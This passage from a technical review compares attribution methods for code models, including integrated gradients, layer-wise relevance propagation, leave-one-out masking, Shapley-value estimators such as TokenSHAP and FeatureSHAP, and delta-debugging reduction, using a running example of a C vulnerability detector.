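Gradients can also be noisy in deep networks. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a remedy from image classification called SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over many copies of the input with random noise added. But averaging doesn't help if the gradient is close to zero all around the input.

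### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Gradients can miss an input's effect where a function is flat, a problem called saturation. For example, a function might rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stay flat after that. At x = 2 its slope is 0, so saliency and input times gradient are both 0, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0.

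Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients along the way. For token $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. That is the full change in output, f(2) − f(0). The general property is called completeness:

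$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness requires the signed sum over the entries of each embedding. An analyst who takes the norm instead loses it.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total every time, and the large errors Nguyen found on OLMoE support this advice.

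Repeated identifiers could easily cause saturation in code. Suppose the detector's score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the evidence it takes from `buf` in the signature and `buf` on line 3, and both equal 1. Both gradients are zero because either occurrence alone is enough to give the maximum score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of a = b = 0 gives each occurrence 0.5, which is more informative. But this 0.5 is a share of a joint effect and doesn't predict the effect of editing one occurrence, since neutralising either one alone would leave the score at 1.

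The case for integrated gradients rests largely on axioms. One of these, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same method, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

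Other reasonable methods can give different answers from integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value. Switching on the inputs one at a time, in both possible orders, and averaging the results gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

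### Choosing a baseline

Completeness makes every score relative to the baseline, and it isn't obvious which input should represent the absence of a program. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding vector for text. They admit that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero naturally represents a word with no importance.

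Another possible baseline is a sequence of padding tokens, which normally fill short inputs to a fixed length. Pintore and colleagues mention this option for vulnerability detectors. Models usually ignore padded positions, though, so the padding embedding may not have any useful meaning.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of a mask token. Its model was trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so it learned that a mask means nothing is known about that position. The paper argues that left-to-right models have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. CodeBERT is somewhere in between, because its original training included masks but left most of the surrounding program visible.

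Suppose the detector outputs 0.92 for the C function, 0.50 for an input of zeros, 0.10 for padding and 0.70 for masks. The token scores then add up to the difference between the function's output and that of the chosen baseline, which is 0.42 for zeros, 0.82 for padding and 0.22 for masks. Each set of scores explains a different change in output, so it would be a mistake to treat disagreement between the three heat maps as random error.

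The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem. A vector halfway between the mask and `<=` is generally not the embedding of any token, and the network's response to it may be largely unrelated to how it processes programs. Only the two ends of the path used in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* are clearly states from training, although the paper describes the whole path that way.

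*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes a variant for English text, discretized integrated gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path better suited to word embeddings. For code, even a path that stays close to real tokens would pass through sequences that no parser would accept if it replaced many tokens at once with their neighbours.

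### The step from `<=` to `<`

A programmer looking at line 2 wants to know whether the detector would still flag the function if the operator were `<`. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in the embedding of `<=`, but no C operator corresponds to such a change, and switching to `<` replaces the embedding with a different one.

The gradient can supply an estimate of the jump. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use this form of input times gradient to compare a model's internal values on two real inputs. For the operator, it would be

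$$F(\texttt{<=}) - F(\texttt{<}) \approx (x_{\texttt{<=}} - x_{\texttt{<}}) \cdot g_{\texttt{<=}}$$

Suppose the detector's score is 0.92 with `<=` and 0.15 with `<`. The true difference is 0.77, but if the score is nearly flat around `<=`, the gradient estimate might be 0.02. The estimate could also be too large. The score could change steeply near `<=`, because the network reacts to an unfamiliar vector, and still be 0.92 for the corrected program.

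Integrated gradients with the corrected program as the baseline correctly gives `<=` the full 0.77, because all the other tokens are the same in both programs and score zero. But running the detector on both programs and subtracting the outputs gives the same number without gradients. Gradients are more useful when there are thousands of possible edits, because a single backward pass gives a rough estimate for each substitution, and the analyst can then run the most promising ones. These gradient methods only work if the original and edited programs have the same number of tokens. If a tokenizer splits `<=` into `<` and `=`, the corrected program is one token shorter and the embeddings no longer line up.

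Integrated gradients with a distant baseline, such as padding, doesn't answer the programmer's question either. In the saturation example, x gets a score of 1, yet lowering x from 2 to 1.5 doesn't change the output. Arora and colleagues cite a more general result, a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. The theorem shows that such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when its input changes locally. It doesn't show that they usually fail in this way for code models.

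### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it replaces derivatives with rules for dividing up credit. It starts with the output score, called the relevance, and distributes it over the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the input. For a unit $j$ that adds up weighted inputs $x_i W_{ji}$ to a total of $z_j$, the basic rule is

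$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ji}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. If they contribute 3 and −1, they receive 1.2 and −0.4. In both cases the total stays at 0.8. This is LRP's conservation property, although constant terms in the network can absorb some of the relevance.

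Transformers don't fit this rule well, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) added rules for this case. When an attention weight multiplies a value vector, each gets half of the relevance. The weight's half continues through the softmax, which converts raw scores into attention weights, using a linear approximation, and then divides equally between the query and the key. The other half continues through the value vector. If a position relied on `<=`, the operator can therefore get credit both for the information it supplied and for attracting attention.

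AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as input times a modified gradient. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the alternatives, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

### Why relevance departs from leave-one-out effects

Leave-one-out is a simple way to measure a token's importance by removing it and recording how much the output changes. It needs one run of the model per token, so a fast approximation would be valuable. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) examines whether LRP provides one.

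They identify two likely sources of error, the first of which is splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product. Consider x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ receives half the relevance, 12, and x₁ and x₂ receive 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. The output is the same, but x₁ and x₃ have swapped scores, which violates implementation invariance. Setting any of the three to zero changes the output by 24, so leave-one-out gives them equal scores.

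You et al. confirmed the problem on two small attention networks without softmax that classified handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function but multiplied in a different order, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both, as its axioms require. However, its scores correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so meeting this requirement did not guarantee that the two methods agreed.

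The second suspected source is the softmax. A head may assign large but similar raw scores to several tokens, which produces nearly equal attention weights. The linear approximation describes small changes around that point and can miss the much larger effect of removing a token. To test this, You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an earlier variant that treats attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the value vectors. They used BERT models that classify film reviews from SST (short texts) and IMDB (longer texts) as positive or negative.

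The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out and its result on a second test, which removes text in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. A larger gap between the two runs means the method separated important from unimportant text better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
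| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | **0.83** | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | **0.52** | **0.26** | 0.79 | **6.75** |
| Leave-one-out | – | – | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, ignoring the attention weights more than doubled the correlation, and most of the gain came from the later layers. Ignoring them in only the last six of twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. On IMDB, ignoring the weights made almost no difference. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, but CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

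The last row of the table also raises doubts about using leave-one-out as the standard. AttnLRP did better than leave-one-out in the removal test, by a factor of two on IMDB. Redundancy could explain this. If a review contains two equally negative phrases, removing either may change little, so leave-one-out gives both a low score, as it would for the two occurrences of `buf`. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore a reason not to read relevance as the effect of a single deletion, but it doesn't prove the relevance scores wrong.

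The poor results for integrated gradients may not hold for other tasks or baselines. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose tokens for steering language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients to be the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested.

### Gradient studies of code models

In an early study, *WheaCha*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) found that integrated gradients often missed the code that determined the prediction in all four models they tested, including CodeBERT. In their example, a model called seq-GNN correctly predicted the name `addItem` for a Java method that inserts an item into a list called `mItems`. The prediction stayed the same when they kept only the expression `mItems.add()`, and it changed when they removed that expression from the full method. Yet none of the five tokens with the highest integrated gradients scores came from that expression,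 although one was a different occurrence of `mItems`.

The highlighted occurrence would have misled someone who wanted to know which code to edit. The attribution may still be correct for the change that integrated gradients measures, since moving all the embeddings away from a baseline differs from deleting an expression.

In a larger study, *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) evaluated eight models on revising code during review, repairing bugs, translating between Java and C#, and writing Java from English descriptions. They then used SHAP to compute attributions for the three strongest models, CodeT5, CodeReviewer and CodeT5+. The paper describes SHAP as treating the model as a black box, but the version it uses needs the model's gradients. That version is GradientExplainer, which extends integrated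 gradients by averaging over randomly sampled baselines.

Each generated token could be attributed to tokens in both the source program and the code generated so far. When a model generated the method name `setTitle`, for instance, the important tokens were `setTitle` and `title` in the source and `void` in its own output. Identifiers and keywords had the highest average scores across ten datasets of code-to-code tasks, while operators and separators were generally in the middle.

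Liu and colleagues infer that the models prioritise syntactic and semantic understanding. The averages don't establish this, because a model that copies names without understanding them would also depend on identifiers. A moderate average for operators is also weak evidence about a case like the C function, where a single operator determines whether the code is safe.

They also tested the scores by replacing input tokens with placeholders. On one set of short Java methods, CodeT5+ originally produced exactly the right revision in 15.2% of cases. Replacing the five lowest-scoring tokens reduced this to 3%, while replacing five random tokens or the five highest-scoring ones reduced it almost to zero. So the ranking contained some information. But replacing only the lowest-scoring token cut accuracy to 9.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-scoring tokens are unimportant.

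Liu and colleagues see this as a lack of robustness in the models. The task may explain much of it. A revised method usually repeats most of the original, and a model can't copy a token that is no longer there, so any missing token can spoil an exact match.

The data also limit what an attribution could reveal. In one test case, the correct revision changes `version == 2` to `version >= 2`. Another has the same source method, but its correct revision also renames the method and replaces the 2 with a named constant. Nothing in the source determines which revision is right, so even a perfect attribution to the source could not explain why the correct revision keeps the 2 in one case and replaces it in the other.

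Few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply gradient attribution to the inputs of code models. Pintore and colleagues use integrated gradients and AttnLRP to look for vulnerable lines of code. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the prompts of language models that design optimization algorithms. It describes the resulting explanations as faithful, but the results of You and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses a backward pass to study whether generated code is correct, but it assigns credit to features inside a simplified copy of the network rather than to input tokens.

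*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* tries to make the scores easier to interpret. For tasks such as error detection, it ranks tokens by integrated gradients and keeps the top ones that together account for half of the total attribution. It then explains each one by the labelled cluster its hidden state belongs to. A label such as "loop variables" may mean more to a programmer than a highlighted `i`. But if integrated gradients picks the wrong occurrence, as it did with `mItems`, the label will describe the wrong token.

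## Masking parts of the input and Shapley values

Masking measures the effect of part of the input by hiding it and running the model again, whereas gradients estimate that effect. It doesn't require access to attention weights or gradients, so it also works on commercial models where these are private. But hiding part of a program often makes it invalid, and the model's response can then be hard to interpret.

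### Leave-one-out, step by step

The simplest version is leave-one-out, the standard against which You and colleagues compared LRP. Some papers call it occlusion. The analyst first chooses a part to test, such as a token, a line or a statement. The next choice is the substitute. The analyst can delete the part, cover it with a mask token, or replace it with a token that another model predicts from the surrounding code. After rerunning the model, the analyst subtracts the new output from the old one. For a part $x$ of the input $X$ and a target quantity $F$, the score is

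$$\text{LOO}(x) = F(X) - F(X \setminus \{x\})$$

where $X \setminus \{x\}$ is the input with $x$ hidden. If hiding line 3 of the C function lowers the detector's output from 0.92 to 0.62, line 3 scores 0.30. A negative score means that the part was holding the output down.

The choice of substitute can change the score completely. The table illustrates this with invented outputs for `<=` on line 2, where the question mark stands for the mask token.

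| Substitute for `<=` | Line 2 | Detector's output | Score of `<=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `if (i n)` | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Mask token | `if (i ? n)` | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Predicted token, `<` | `if (i < n)` | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Predicted token, `<=` | `if (i <= n)` | 0.92 | 0 |

Deletion leaves a syntax error, which may cause part of the drop to 0.55. The mask token leaves the operator unknown, and the detector still classifies the function as suspicious. Only the predicted `<` tests the detector on the repaired function. But a predictor could just as well fill in the original `<=`, and the operator would then score zero however much the detector relied on it.

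Replacing hidden tokens with predicted ones works poorly for repeated identifiers. If the analyst hides the `i` in `buf[i]`, a good predictor will probably restore it, because `i` appears on the line above. The input is then unchanged, so every occurrence of a variable could score zero.

Libraries differ in how they choose the replacement text for their users. In an example from shapiq, a Python library for Shapley-based explanations, mask tokens replace the hidden words of a film review, and the scores are relative to a review with every word masked. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats the replacement text as a way to steer the interpretation. This is useful if the analyst has a specific alternative in mind, such as `<`, but it makes scores hard to interpret without knowing the replacement text.

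### When the masked program is broken

A masked input can be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the masked part was unimportant.

This problem is worse for code than for English. A reader can usually understand a sentence with one word missing, but only three of the 31 single-token deletions from the C function leave code that compiles: the minus sign and either `return`. Deleting the opening brace breaks the whole function. Deleting the parameter `unsigned i` leaves two uses of an undeclared variable, and deleting only the `i` on line 3 leaves `buf[]`. If the detector was trained only on functions that compiled, nothing in its training determined how it should respond to these inputs. A high score for the brace might show only that the detector reacts to a missing brace.

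How unusual an edited input is also depends on the model and the task. A completion model routinely receives unfinished programs, so cutting off the end of a function may be harmless, while a missing bracket in the middle is unusual. When the input is an English request for code, deleting a sentence normally leaves a readable request.

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) try to limit the problem by changing each token only slightly. They add random noise to one token's embedding at a time and search for the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. They then add the smallest of these amounts to each token's embedding in turn and record how far the probability of the original prediction falls.

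Noiser was tested on three English tasks with six language models, using a faithfulness score on which random attributions get 0. It averaged between 1.8 and 5.6, depending on the task, compared with 0.5 to 3.7 for occlusion and 0.4 to 1.5 for LIME, a sampling method. The score may favour Noiser because it is based on randomly blanking parts of the token vectors, which is more like adding noise than deletion. For code, adding slight noise to `<=` has the same limitation as a gradient, because it can't show how the model would respond to `<`.

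### Redundancy

Leave-one-out fails when cues are redundant, like the two occurrences of `buf`, even if every masked input is natural. Suppose a detector outputs 0.1 when neither of two cues is present and 0.9 when either or both are. Removing one cue leaves the output at 0.9, so each cue scores zero, although together they raise the output by 0.8.

Leave-one-out scores make the opposite error when the output depends on a combination of features. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) give the example of two features that produce an output of 1 together and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the total effect.

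Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both cases. The method adds the parts of the input one at a time and credits each part with the resulting change in the output. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the detector example, the cue added first raises the output by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4. In the example from Naudot and colleagues, whichever feature is added second gets a credit of 1, so each feature's average is 0.5.

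The general formula for part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $S$ is a set of parts that are already visible, and $v(S)$ is the target quantity when only those parts are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$, so every size of $S$, from 0 to $n - 1$, has the same total weight in the average.

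Like integrated gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, so they add up to the full 0.8 in the detector example. Parts that always contribute equally get equal values, and a part that never changes the model's output when added to any subset gets zero.

Shapley values do not solve the off-distribution problem, and for code they can make it worse. Leave-one-out hides one token at a time, but half of the weight in a Shapley value goes to inputs with half or more of the other tokens missing. A typical subset of the C function might read `get * , n { <= ] return }`. Masking whole statements instead of single tokens reduces the problem, but removing a declaration still leaves later statements using an undeclared variable.

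### Estimating the values by sampling

An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the $n$ parts, which takes $2^n$ runs. For the 31 tokens of the C function, that is over two billion runs. Treating each of its five lines as a part reduces this to 32. Explaining generated text takes more computation, because each run may have to produce a whole new output. *TextGenSHAP*, by Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, introduces optimizations specific to language models that cut the time for token-level explanations of long documents from hours to minutes.

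A common approach is to sample some of the orders. *Shapley Value Sampling* in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, starts from a baseline input and adds the features in a random order, recording how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with new orders and averages the results. Users can group features so that, for example, all the tokens of a statement are added in the same step.

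LIME creates many copies of the input with random parts hidden, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which parts are present. The coefficients are the attribution scores. If all four combinations of the two cues being present or hidden get equal weight, the coefficients are 0.4 each, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. As this weighting gets stronger, both coefficients approach zero, because hiding only one cue doesn't change the output.

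SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Its KernelSHAP method also fits a linear model to masked copies of the input, but weights the copies so that the model's coefficients equal the Shapley values when the copies cover every subset of the input's parts. SHAP also includes the gradient-based version that Liu and colleagues applied to code models.

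Naudot and colleagues examine a compromise that needs fewer runs than full Shapley values. It calculates Shapley values only within a window that slides along the input, while everything outside the window stays visible. A window of one part is leave-one-out, and a window over the whole input gives the full Shapley values. The two occurrences of `buf` both score zero unless they are in the same window, because otherwise one always remains visible. They are 16 tokens apart, so the window must cover 17 tokens, which requires up to 131,072 runs for each position of the window.

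*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapted the idea to models that generate text. The method tests every version of the prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random sample of other subsets of its tokens. It measures how similar each response is to the response to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that leave it out, rescaled so that scores can be compared across prompts.

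Despite the name, this difference is a Banzhaf value, not a Shapley value, when the sample contains every subset. It weights all subsets equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives each subset size the same total weight. For instance, if the output is 1 when three parts are all present and 0 otherwise, each part has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted words on average, compared with 0.019 when a language model judged the words' importance and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show almost no difference, so a gap of 0.017 suggests the measurements were noisy and TokenSHAP's advantage is less impressive than it looks.

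### Comparing generated programs

A code generator outputs a program rather than a number, as a detector does, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a change. Suppose a request for the C function includes the phrases "name the array buf" and "if i is at most n". The model calls the array `arr` if the first phrase is removed, and writes the correct condition, `i < n`, if the second is removed. The table compares three ways of scoring the phrases, again with invented figures. The function has two tests, one that uses a valid position and one that checks that it returns −1 when i = n.

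| Phrase removed | Fall in probability of `<=` | Share of tokens that change | Fall in share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "name the array buf" | 0.00 | **0.06** | 0.00 |
| "if i is at most n" | **0.80** | 0.03 | **−0.50** |

Text similarity gives the naming phrase twice as much weight as the phrase that caused the bug, because the naming phrase changes two tokens instead of one. The probability of `<=` identifies the right phrase, but only because the analyst already knew which token to check. Test results also identify it, and the negative sign shows that the phrase made the program worse, but they would not have done so without the test for i = n.

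Random sampling adds another source of error when the model writes a new program for each masked prompt. Suppose a model writes `<=` in 60% of its programs with a certain phrase in the prompt and in 40% without it. The phrase raises the frequency by 0.2, but an analyst who compares one program from each prompt gets a difference of 1 in 36% of cases, 0 in 48%, and −1 in the remaining 16%, where the phrase appears to make `<=` less likely.

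Naudot and colleagues show that sampling the model's output also breaks the guarantee that Shapley values add up to the total change in output. The calculation uses the result for each subset several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. These terms should cancel, but they don't if the model gives a different output each time. Storing the first output for each subset and reusing it makes the total correct again, but an unusual first output can still distort the scores of several parts of the input.

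Another solution is greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable token. This makes the results more repeatable, but it can exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. If `<=` and `<` are the only possible tokens, a fall in the probability of `<=` from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the program, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

### FeatureSHAP

Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, mask larger units that mean something to programmers. Their method, FeatureSHAP, first released in 2025, builds on TokenSHAP and needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

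FeatureSHAP first splits the input into features. For English requests, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, copies out coherent segments such as a requirement or a description of the return value. The segments must reproduce the original text exactly when joined. For code, a parser separates the function's declaration from its top-level statements. In the C function, this rule would put lines 2 and 3 into one feature, since line 3 is inside the if-statement. The faulty test and the illegal read would then share a score, so the method wouldn't require choosing one as "the vulnerable line", but it couldn't help with that choice either.

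FeatureSHAP next removes features, runs the model again, and compares each new output with the original. It compares generated code using CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording with similarity in syntax trees and data flow. It compares English summaries using BERTScore, which measures the similarity between a language model's vectors for the two texts. Vitale and colleagues decided against using test results because the original and the altered program may both fail, which would hide any difference between them. Their objection is reasonable, but a single wrong operator would still barely change the CodeBLEU score.

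FeatureSHAP was evaluated on writing Python functions from BigCodeBench and summarising Python functions from CodeSearchNet. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-4.1-nano, all with greedy decoding. To explain generated code, FeatureSHAP needed about seven altered prompts on average, compared with 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, an explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP.

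Exact Shapley values for an input with seven features would require 128 prompts, so seven prompts are far too few. Vitale and colleagues give exact values as their reason for excluding inputs with more than 12 features. But they also report setting the sampling ratio to zero, which leaves only the prompts with a single feature missing. With that setting, FeatureSHAP is essentially leave-one-out with rescaled scores.

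It therefore has the same problem with redundancy, which is common in requests for code. One BigCodeBench prompt describes its task twice, first as searching for a string in the JSON files of a directory, and then as scanning the directory for JSON files and checking each one for the string. Removing either description would probably leave the task clear, so both could receive low scores.

### The injected-feature test

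Researchers can rarely know the correct attribution for a real prompt, so Vitale and colleagues added a feature that should receive no attribution. This was either a nonsensical sentence, such as a claim about zebras navigating caves by sonar, or a feature taken from a different task. They kept only the cases in which the insertion did not change the model's output at all, and measured the inserted feature's share of the attribution.

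The table shows the mean share for two of the four models when generating code. In the tests with borrowed features, Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate each feature's importance from the prompt and the output.

| Method | Nonsense, Qwen 32B | Nonsense, GPT-4.1-nano | Borrowed, Qwen 32B | Borrowed, GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | **0.010** | **0.029** | **0.018** | 0.025 |
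| TokenSHAP, added up per feature | 0.054 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5-mini's estimate | – | – | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.146 | 0.163 |
| Prompts kept | 341 | 127 | 145 | 54 |

FeatureSHAP's median was zero for every model and task. The difference from GPT-5-mini in the last column was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini never ran the altered prompts, so a method can do well on this test by detecting an out-of-place sentence, without measuring what the model depends on. Vitale and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-5-mini.

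FeatureSHAP's own success is simpler to explain, because the experiment's design almost guarantees that the inserted feature gets the lowest possible score. Leave-one-out tests the feature by removing it, which restores the original prompt, apart from possible differences in spacing. The filter had already established that the output for that prompt is the same. TokenSHAP instead removes one token at a time from the inserted sentence. The filter doesn't guarantee that the output stays the same after those changes, so some of the attribution TokenSHAP gives to the sentence may reflect real effects.

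The inserted feature could have a nonzero score even with exact Shapley values. Under the definition in Naudot and colleagues, a feature is guaranteed a zero only if adding it to any subset of the other features leaves the output unchanged, but the filter checks only one subset, the full original prompt. For example, removing either of the two redundant cues leaves the output unchanged, yet each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

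An inserted feature could behave similarly. Suppose a prompt about strings also contains the borrowed instruction "implement binary search". The model might ignore it when the other requirements are visible, but if most of them are hidden, it might well write a binary search, which makes its output less like the original program. In an input with seven features, the filter determines the instruction's effect for only one of the seven subset sizes, and the Shapley value weights all seven sizes equally. If the instruction lowers the similarity by 0.1 on average at the other six sizes, its Shapley value is −0.1 × 6/7, or about −0.09.

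A correct Shapley estimate could therefore do worse on this test than leave-one-out. Whether that is a flaw in Shapley values depends on what the user wants to know. The leave-one-out score of zero is right for a developer who wants to know if a sentence affected this particular program, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model would use the sentence if the rest of the prompt were different.

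The filter also restricts the evidence to prompts on which the model was unusually stable. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, but only 54 remained for GPT-4.1-nano with borrowed features. In most of the others, the insertion changed the program, even if only in its wording. The test can't show whether FeatureSHAP measures such effects correctly.

### The survey of practitioners

Vitale and colleagues also showed six FeatureSHAP explanations to 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry. Participants saw the input, the output and the highlighted features. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although faithfulness received a 3 on one code generation example.

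For faithfulness, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important ones behind the output. They could answer only from their own sense of what should matter, so their ratings measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Participants also gave only their opinions on usefulness, since the survey didn't measure whether the highlights improved their decisions. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the rest. Other researchers have compared SHAP scores with programmers' eye movements, which gives evidence about plausibility that doesn't depend on ratings.

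## Reducing a program to the smallest part that keeps the prediction

Attribution scores rank the parts of a program but don't set a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant parts. Program reduction instead deletes code piece by piece, keeping each deletion only if the model's prediction stays the same. The remaining code serves as the explanation.

Because its deletions accumulate, reduction keeps one of two redundant cues, whereas leave-one-out marks both as unimportant. If either occurrence of `buf` is enough for the label "vulnerable", reduction deletes one and then has to keep the other. Which one it keeps depends only on the order of the tests.

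### Delta debugging

The standard algorithm, delta debugging, comes from software testing. Zeller and Hildebrandt published it in 2002 to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often included long web pages that were mostly irrelevant to the failure. To explain a code model, researchers replace the condition "the browser still fails" with "the model still makes the same prediction". The algorithm works on a sequence of elements, which can be lines, tokens or characters:

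1. Split the current program into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each piece on its own. If one keeps the prediction, continue with that piece and set n back to 2.
3. Otherwise, test each complement, which is the program without one of the pieces. If one keeps the prediction, continue with it and lower n by one.
4. If every test fails, double n and try again with smaller pieces. Stop when the pieces are single elements and every test fails.

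The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining element would change the prediction. If the analyst accepts only valid programs, an element also stays when removing it would make the program invalid.

For a short example, take the lines of the C function as elements and require every candidate to compile. The detector calls a function vulnerable if its output is above 0.5, and its outputs are again invented. Splitting the function in two gives lines 1–2 and lines 3–5, and neither half compiles. With four pieces (line 1, line 2, line 3, and lines 4–5), no piece compiles on its own, but the function without line 2 does. The detector still flags it, so the search continues from there. The algorithm tries 15 different candidates in total, and only four of them compile:

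| Lines kept | Body of the function | Detector's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | `return buf[i]; return -1;` | 0.88 | Continue with this program |
| 1, 4, 5 | `return -1;` | 0.07 | Reject |
| 1, 3, 5 | `return buf[i];` | 0.85 | Continue with this program |
| 1, 5 | (empty) | 0.04 | Reject |

When the search ends, only the signature, `return buf[i];` and the closing brace remain. Deleting the `return` statement would change the prediction, and deleting either of the other lines would break the program.

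A 1-minimal program isn't always the smallest one. Suppose the elements are tokens and the reduced function has an extra pair of braces around its return statement. Deleting either brace alone would break the program, so both stay, although deleting them together would be harmless. Guaranteeing the smallest program can require testing every subset of the elements, whereas the number of tests in delta debugging grows at most with the square of the program's length.

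The algorithm also checks only whether the predicted label stays the same, so the reduction would still have counted as a success if the detector's output had fallen from 0.92 to 0.51.

### Checking whether the bug survives

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used delta debugging to test whether vulnerability detectors respond to vulnerabilities. Their method, P2IM, takes a vulnerable function that the detector has correctly flagged and reduces it token by token. Every intermediate program must compile, still be flagged by the detector, and contain either the original bug or no bug, so that the reduction doesn't introduce a new one. Infer, a static analyser that looks for bugs without running the code, checks this last condition. When Infer's result for the original function didn't match the recorded bug,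 Suneja and colleagues compared lines instead.

If the final snippet has no bug, they conclude that the detector relied on something else. They measure how often this happens with signal-aware recall. Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. Signal-aware recall counts a flagged function only if its snippet still contains the bug:

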